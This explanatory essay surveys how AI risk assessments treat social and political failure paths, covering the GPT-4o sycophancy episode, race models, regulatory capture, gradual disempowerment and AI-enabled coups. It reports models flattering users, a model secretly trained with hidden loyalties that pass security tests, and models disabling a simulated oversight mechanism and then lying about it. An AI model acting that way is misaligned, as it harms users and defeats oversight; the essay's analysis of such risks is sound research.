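# Do Technically Dominated AI Risk Assessments Miss Social and Political Failure Paths?

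## What does it mean for an AI risk assessment to miss a social or political failure path?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm artificial intelligence could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Companies, government bodies and expert panels write these assessments, and warnings from AI researchers now influence politics. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts that in September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated to the EU parliament a warning from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco about the "risk of extinction from AI".

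Many influential assessments are technically dominated, meaning that their authors, methods or evidence come mainly from computer science and engineering. Critics argue that these assessments miss social and political failure paths. Some of these critics work in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and govern science and technology. A failure path is a chain of causes that ends in serious harm. It is social or political if incentives, institutions, markets, states or public reactions are essential links in that chain.

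### One launch, told twice

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the technical explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. No launch test measured this behaviour, known as sycophancy, and the existing tests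 had good results. On this account, the remedy is to correct the weighting of the reward signals and add the missing test.

Two New York Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), give a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the share of people who came back to the chatbot daily or weekly had become an important measure of success inside the company. The winning version of the update, which staff called HH, did well on this measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off, but the company released it anyway. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a safer model, the head of ChatGPT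 told all employees that it wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The two accounts differ little on the facts. OpenAI itself wrote that some expert testers had doubts and that launching was "the wrong call". The accounts differ in how far they trace the cause. If the explanation stops at the reward signal, a sycophancy test is a sufficient fix. But if the cause also includes what the company was measuring and who could halt a launch, the same pressure may lead to a different problem that the tests miss.

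Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update alone, which was live for only a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the version that replaced it was also too sycophantic, but the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

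### Four kinds of assessment

The International AI Safety Report is the best known of the international scientific reports that review research for governments. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a complement to that report, sets out research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

A company's safety framework (often called a "frontier safety framework") is its published set of rules on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

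In expert surveys, specialists give probabilities or rankings. Some are Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's. Others compare specialists with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Model evaluations test a particular model, usually before release. OpenAI's account of the April launch lists automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and trials on a small share of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user".

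It would be unreasonable to fault a test of a model's chemistry knowledge for not covering elections, but the same omission is harder to excuse in a report that advises governments on AI risk as a whole.

### Four ways to miss a path

"Missing" a path can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A path is *left out* when it lies outside the assessment's scope. To show this, a critic needs the text and a list of paths to compare it with. Bareis and colleagues did something similar for academic work on existential risk from AI. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers, gathered in September 2024, and found that perspectives that take in infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies "remain scarce". This finding is about journal articles and doesn't show what company frameworks and official reports cover. The way harms are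 labelled can also hide an omission. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety research, argues that the field's scope decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

A path is *rated too low* when the assessment lists it but underestimates its probability or severity. Either error lowers the rating, because analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. This kind of miss is the hardest to prove, because a critic has to know roughly what the right number was.

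Assessors can also assume that institutions will keep working, in which case the failure path is *held constant*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case. Engineers often calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components. Those probabilities presuppose proper maintenance, but the calculation leaves out whether anyone will keep funding it. To demonstrate this kind of miss, a critic finds the assumption, varies it and checks whether the result changes.

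Finally, a path may be *named but not acted on*, meaning that somebody identified it but no test, safeguard or decision followed. The evidence for this is in written records. Kroll and colleagues think industrial disasters usually happen this way, with hazards that were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". The sycophancy case fits too. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged the behaviour, and staff had discussed the risk for a while, yet no launch test covered it. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

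The same question is now before American courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight states are suing the company, alleging that the harms were foreseeable and that it undermined safety in pursuit of profit. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. These are allegations, and showing that a harm was foreseeable proves less than showing that someone wrote it down and ignored it.

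The remedy depends on whether the assessment omitted a failure path or managers read and overruled a warning about it. Adding political scientists as authors might fix the first problem but not the second.

One episode can involve several kinds of miss. OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus", so its review partly left that use out. Its list of pre-launch checks also doesn't cover the company's own eagerness to launch, which the process in effect treated as fixed.

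Omissions are harder to spot because official documents and researchers define "systemic risk" differently. In the International AI Safety Report, it means harm from the wide adoption of AI. In EU law, it means large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, use it for risk that emerges from the interaction between AI systems and society. They complain that assessments often overlook this risk because they focus on the technology. A company could therefore assess "systemic risk" exactly as the EU defines it and still leave out most of the risks that concern Allaham and colleagues. "Structural risk" is a narrower term for risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and power relations, without any single misuse or accident.

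### Underweighted compared with what?

Saying that an assessment underweighted a path requires a standard for how much weight the path deserved. There are four candidate standards, all of them flawed.

Later events are a poor test of whether an assessment missed a failure path. If assessors gave a path a 5% chance and it happened, they may still have been right. Only a long run of forecasts can show that the events they rate at 5% happen too often. The worst outcomes on these lists have never happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the assessment. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts, so the event's absence doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

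Accident inquiries go deeper, since investigators can read the memos and question the people involved. But they start from disasters, so an inquiry that finds a rushed, secretive organisation behind an explosion has not counted the similar organisations where nothing exploded. Inquiries can also miss the institutional cause. Kroll and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

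Another option is to ask other experts. A Delphi study or a panel of superforecasters produces numbers to compare with the assessment's own, but experts can agree and still be wrong, and the choice of experts may determine the answer. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI ethics research, which draws partly on STS, diagnoses failure differently from AI safety research. Safety researchers often look for a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social and technical system that reproduces old inequities. A panel from either field would therefore find the other's assessment lopsided.

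Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Harm turned up most often alongside misuse, poor governance and the deployment setting, and less often alongside defects in the model. This is very direct evidence for the critics, and the sample is large. But Jiao and colleagues call their findings about types of failure provisional, because their coders agreed only moderately on them, and they claim association rather than cause.

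One case from Jiao and colleagues shows why the coders struggled. An AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a general robustness and reliability failure, which is a technical category. Yet they write that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the escalation procedure, in which no human checked the alert before armed officers responded. Because they assign each incident only one primary cause, their count of causes partly reflects that coding rule.

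Reports of harm also depend on who is reporting. Allaham and colleagues sorted news articles from six countries by the AI risks they described. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave the most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets gave the most to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Even a complete archive of incidents would not include kinds of harm that have not yet occurred.

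### The charge, and the case for a narrow scope

Kroll and colleagues state the charge about as strongly as anyone has. They accuse AI safety researchers of wrongly assuming that AI is too novel for the lessons of safety science, and of setting out to reinvent safety from scratch. Safety science, which grew out of studying accidents in aviation, nuclear power and industry, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers, budgets and regulators. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so even a perfect test of a model cannot establish safety. Kroll and colleagues also argue that researchers, developers and the media turn to an unrepresentative technical elite for answers to social questions, and that sidelining the people who study sociotechnical systems "is itself a recipe for disaster".

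For the history behind this, Kroll and colleagues rely on Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied the field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues traced this community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Kroll and colleagues quote their statement that the community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly cites the study as evidence of a possible monoculture with outsized influence on policy.

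A monoculture is a good reason to suspect blind spots, but it doesn't show that an assessment gave any particular risk the wrong weight. Kroll and colleagues also go further than this criticism requires, since they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Someone could accept everything they write about organisations and still think that losing control of a very capable system is a real danger, with both social and technical causes.

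The defence of technical assessments that leave out politics begins from the division of labour. A team that measures whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is doing work that few others can do, and would do it worse if it also had to forecast elections. Whether this defence covers the whole field depends on what AI safety is for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that this view is in tension with how safety researchers talk about their own work. Ignoring politics is a gap in the field on the simple view, but it may just be specialisation if the field has a narrower job.

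Defenders can add that technical researchers do pay attention to politics and have written much of the work on political risk themselves. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", but it also identifies social causes of failure. Bengio and colleagues, a largely technical group, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. On child sexual abuse imagery, they judge the science comparatively mature and say the bottleneck is standards and adoption.

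If technical assessors leave social and political risks to others, someone has to assess those risks, and the findings have to reach whoever decides on a launch or a law. In the interview study *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts from the safety and ethics camps said they shared goals but had trouble finding one another. One participant thought the safety field was still too young to treat research on people as a required part of an evaluation.

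## Through what political, economic and institutional paths could AI cause large-scale harm?

In 2019 most writing on AI risk sorted harms into misuse, in which someone uses AI for a bad purpose, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and options, and the idea of structural risk grew out of their essay. Their first example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking railway timetables forced European states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. In this account, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or breaking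 down, though historians still argue about how much they mattered.

AI could create similar pressure between nuclear powers. Deterrence depends on each state keeping enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. If AI helps one state find another's missiles and submarines, the second state may feel it has to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. Any resulting war might not involve AI weapons.

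Incentives also shape how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. As a rough test, a cause is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, and replacing one engineer at Uber would have left these pressures in place. The category is imprecise, since someone at Uber still made a bad decision, and most disasters mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives. It is probably more useful to ask whether each harm has structural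 causes than to treat structural harms as a third category.

Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had done research on war and reputation. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the people working on AI policy, but complained that social scientists other than economists had been slow to take an interest in AI. If they were right, technical researchers didn't simply shut other disciplines out.

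### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. It is the best-known formal model of a structural risk, and it predates the term "structural risk". Bostrom, a philosopher, and his two co-authors wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weak skills by cutting corners. When µ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*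 stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or total safety if that number exceeds 1.

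Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger here, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. Teams that know nothing about them all choose the same level of caution. Once a team knows that it is weak, it sees that it must take risks to win. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*. This is the most caution it can take without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. A leader can therefore be completely safe if it is far ahead, but takes hardly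 any precautions if the runner-up is almost level.

This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to disclose how capable their models are, because rivals would also learn how close the race is. But where skill and enmity both matter little, public information is safer than private information, although ignorance is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. They would rather reduce enmity through shared technology, joint projects and mergers. In the table, halving enmity among five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

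The model assumes that precautions slow a team down. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers can see, since customers avoid products that fail. But at Uber, the safety feature made the product look worse, so engineers turned it off. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. It makes the general point that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

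A more serious limitation is that the model includes no government or other institutions. The number of teams and their enmity are fixed inputs, and nobody can fine a team for choosing a low *s*. The model's percentages show the direction of the incentives, but reading them as forecasts would be a mistake.

### Regulators who serve the companies they regulate

A regulator could stop the race by making every team take the same precautions. That remedy can fail through regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that companies didn't influence isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or produces a good law.

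Regulatory capture begins with a shortage of expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to the people who do, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. The companies can then influence which problems the government considers and which remedies look realistic. The resulting rules may be weak or full of exemptions. Capture does harm indirectly, by removing the safeguard against another danger, such as an AI race or an unsafe product.

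In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in AI policy, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. In one example, companies tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold that defines an advanced model. Both changes would leave the law in place but apply it to fewer systems.

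People disagree about which kind of law a captured government would pass. In the classic theory, established companies want strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed instead feared weak rules or none. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that legislators who rush to protect the public may invite capture.

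If strict rules, weak rules and no rules can all be signs of capture, it is easy to accuse someone of it. The definition used by Wei and colleagues helps because it requires the accuser to show both a bad outcome and the influence behind it. But their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so people can still disagree about which outcomes are bad. Most of the interviewees didn't think that American policy had been captured yet.

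Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to influence how people talk about AI, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The companies' most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that the tactics are common and varied, but it doesn't show how often they work. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't set out to measure the extent of capture. Their best evidence of an outcome is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They report that its drafters, working with industry, diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

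Wei and colleagues would intervene early in this path by giving governments and civil society their own technical experts and funding AI research with money from outside the industry. They also want companies to disclose more about their lobbying. The broader and angrier of the two studies of corporate power came mainly from computer scientists. Most of Birhane's co-authors work in computing departments, while Wei was at Harvard Law School and the research organisation RAND.

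### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if a captured government no longer needed the voters, taxpayers and soldiers it now depends on.

They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work, so a ruler who wants a rich country and a strong army has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

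The economic path begins when AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for most human thinking. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may take over those too. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change. About 60% of American GDP now goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend and so less say over what the economy produces.

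A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their people. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order, and officials, who can interpret a harsh law leniently.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community. But AI systems that write, select and spread ideas could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other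 companies' models.

All this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs.

It's hard to say where to interrupt the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part as a flowchart and places most of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious measure, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, may only move the problem, because people who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than people whose taxes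 pay for it. They propose measuring the decline in human influence, for instance by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, and limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would notice what was happening and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. He argues that in their scenario, feedback always makes matters worse and the public mostly looks on. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the union contracts and strikes through which writers have recently contested the use of AI.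 He also doubts that the change would be global, since the EU and China have very different institutions from the United States.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence both law and public opinion, and a state with good enough surveillance could break up a protest before it had any effect. The Luddites don't settle the argument either, because they resisted and power looms spread anyway. A lot may depend on the order of events. A revolt could succeed if people lose their jobs while the state still relies on human soldiers and police, but probably not if governments automate the security forces first.

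Resistance itself could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has pushed out. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. That would be a social failure, and it could happen even if the technology never did what people feared.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, none of whom lists a social science department as an affiliation. Two work at universities known for machine learning, in Montreal and Toronto. The paper nevertheless gives a detailed account of political failure and calls for help from economists, sociologists and anthropologists. Jedlička argues that it holds the public's reaction constant, which is a subtler mistake than leaving politics out and one that a sociologist might have caught.

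### A small group takes power

Gradual disempowerment does not require a malicious actor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what such an actor could do once AI can replace soldiers and officials. Davidson came to the subject from technical forecasting. The host of the podcast AXRP introduces him in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) as a researcher on AI takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

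People who plan a coup have always needed accomplices, and any accomplice may refuse or talk. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A president or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass its security tests and later run military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy until nobody could stop them.

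Each route can be countered in a different way. Governments can require that military AI refuse illegal orders and answer to more than one authority. Outside auditors can search models for hidden loyalties. Buying from several suppliers prevents one compromised company from controlling everything, and sharing access to the best systems reduces the advantage of insiders. These safeguards have to be in place before the armed forces depend on AI.

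Legislators and generals have the most to lose from such a coup, so they have good reason to reject an army that one person could control. But they may feel they have no choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself "at an operational disadvantage". Legislators also can't object to a hidden loyalty that the tests don't reveal. Still, no one has carried out a coup like this, and the argument is based on what past coups needed.

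This path is unusual because progress on the main technical problem could make it worse. The more reliably an AI system follows instructions, the more useful it is to someone giving it illegal ones. Such a system would score well on an evaluation that tested only obedience. Unreliable AI wouldn't make anyone safe, though, because a plotter who hands an army to AI has removed the people who could have stopped the AI from taking power for itself. Both technical and political safeguards are therefore necessary, and searching AI systems for hidden loyalties is a job for technical researchers.

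### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, which requires no plotter or single dominant cause, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

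She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through the system's connections, grows as failures reinforce one another, and eventually pushes the system past a threshold. Power grids behave this way when one station's failure overloads the next.

In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones haven't appeared in large numbers. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments add still more. Power cuts are much harder for a society to get through when many people are out of work and nobody believes official announcements.

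Because the damage builds up slowly, there are many places to intervene, and better security for household devices would help even if nothing else changed. But it is hard to know how urgent it is to act. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems trivial. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed measure of how much damage a society can withstand. She leaves the thresholds to later work, and without them almost any bad news can seem to confirm the hypothesis.

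Jedlička makes the same objection here as to Kulveit and colleagues, that the feedback runs in only one direction. People might respond to fake videos by becoming more careful about what they believe. But Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and her diagram shows a jagged line that rises overall. Whether the line really rises is an empirical question. One sign that it does would be institutions taking longer to recover from each new shock.

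In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that his concerns about extinction were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right that social harms are dangerous in combination, assessors who score each one separately will rate all of them too low.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from many companies and universities, partly supports Kasirzadeh's view. It warns that AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another" and finds that structural effects are building up in employment and education. But it lists these effects separately from catastrophic risks, which mainly cover loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It recommends monitoring and early adjustment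 for slow-building effects, and tests and capability thresholds before a system's release for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse. The kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes would belong in both groups, and testing a single model before release would be unlikely to reveal it.

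## What do AI risk assessments cover, and who writes them?

Critics say that AI risk assessments leave out social and political paths to failure, which is the easiest of their claims to check. Some assessments list many social risks and others list almost none, but their authors' backgrounds explain little of the difference.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An early version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered jobs, the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't, market concentration, energy use, privacy and copyright. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), gave each of these topics its own section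 under systemic risks. Its other categories were malicious use (fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons) and malfunctions (unreliability, bias, loss of control).

So the January 2025 edition plainly didn't leave society out. In the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cut the list heavily:

| Topic in January 2025 | Treatment in February 2026 |
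|---|---|
| Labour markets | Own section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | No section among the risks; partly covered as a difficulty for risk management |
| Gap between countries in AI research | No section |
| Environment, privacy, copyright | Outside the new scope |
| Bias (listed as a malfunction) | Outside the new scope |
| No section on human autonomy | New section on human autonomy |

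The tables of contents give a rough measure of the change. Systemic risks filled about 39 of the 87 pages on particular risks in 2025 and about 12 of the 51 in 2026.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report's scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI and other bodies that study the broader concerns. They also cite the Bletchley declaration, in which governments emphasised risks at the frontier but recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as well.

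This reason explains some of the cuts. Bengio had already listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms in 2025, so they were no longer emerging. But it doesn't explain why the table of contents has no section on coups or gradual disempowerment. Both would require AI that can replace soldiers, officials or most workers, which makes them clear examples of emerging risks.

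Parts of these paths appear. The section on loss of control deals with "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote distinguishes these from "passive" scenarios, in which people lose control by relying on AI too much, and refers readers to the section on autonomy for a partial discussion. But that section is mostly about individuals. In one study it cites, after several months of using AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Other passages deal with people who accept a machine's mistakes or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Near the end, Bengio and colleagues note that such effects could accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross a threshold, much as Kasirzadeh describes, but call this possibility "highly speculative".

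The section on labour covers employment, wages and inequality. It mentions that income may shift from workers to the owners of capital, but not that lost wages could then lead to lost political influence, which worries Kulveit and colleagues. A reader could conclude that automation is a problem only for employment policy.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss competition between companies and between countries in the chapter on risk management. There is a case for putting it there, because an AI race does no damage until it produces an unsafe system or a conflict. But a policymaker who reads only the chapter on risks could miss it.

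When Bengio writes that the 2025 edition "focuses primarily on technical aspects of AI progress", he is describing its discussion of how fast AI will improve. The statement isn't about which risks the report includes, so critics can't use it to show that the report neglects non-technical risks. The discussion does have a real omission, because Bengio acknowledges that progress depends partly on how governments regulate AI but says the report doesn't discuss how different approaches to regulation might change the speed of progress.

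### Mandate or discipline?

The 2026 edition dropped most of the sections on society, even though five of the 24 people in its writing group had written about social and political failure paths. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had written about coups, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud about gradual disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh about accumulating harms. None of the five had been in the 2025 writing group, so if the writers' interests determined the scope, the 2026 edition should have covered more politics than its predecessor.

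The senior advisers didn't change much. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts advised on both editions, but roughly two thirds of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 were computer scientists or engineers. Advisers have limited power because they review a draft and the writing team decides which comments to accept.

There is some evidence on the other side. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, is a philosopher who has published on human autonomy and AI, and autonomy is the only social topic it added. Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy used to train language models, was in the 2025 writing group but not in the 2026 one, and the 2026 edition had no environmental section. The second example suggests that an editor may choose the topics first and then find people to write about them. If so, we can't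 learn much about why a topic is missing by counting the writers' disciplines.

Mandate is therefore the better explanation, but Bengio's team had discretion in interpreting it. Both editions stem from the governments' 2023 request, which the team read broadly in 2025 and narrowly in 2026, after what Bengio calls extensive consultation. The narrower scope was a choice about how to divide the work with other bodies, and it leaves a gap unless those bodies cover the topics this report dropped.

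The available evidence probably influenced the choice of topics too. Loss of control gets a full section, partly because researchers can experiment on it, even though it has never happened in the report's sense and experts disagree about whether it could. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on a government, so a review of scientific evidence will tend to cover models in more detail than parliaments, even if political scientists write it.

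### Four named risks in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this and gives companies that follow it a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the Code obliges its signatories to act on each risk they identify.

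Signatories must always assess four risks, which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, define as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents of these kinds.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
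- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

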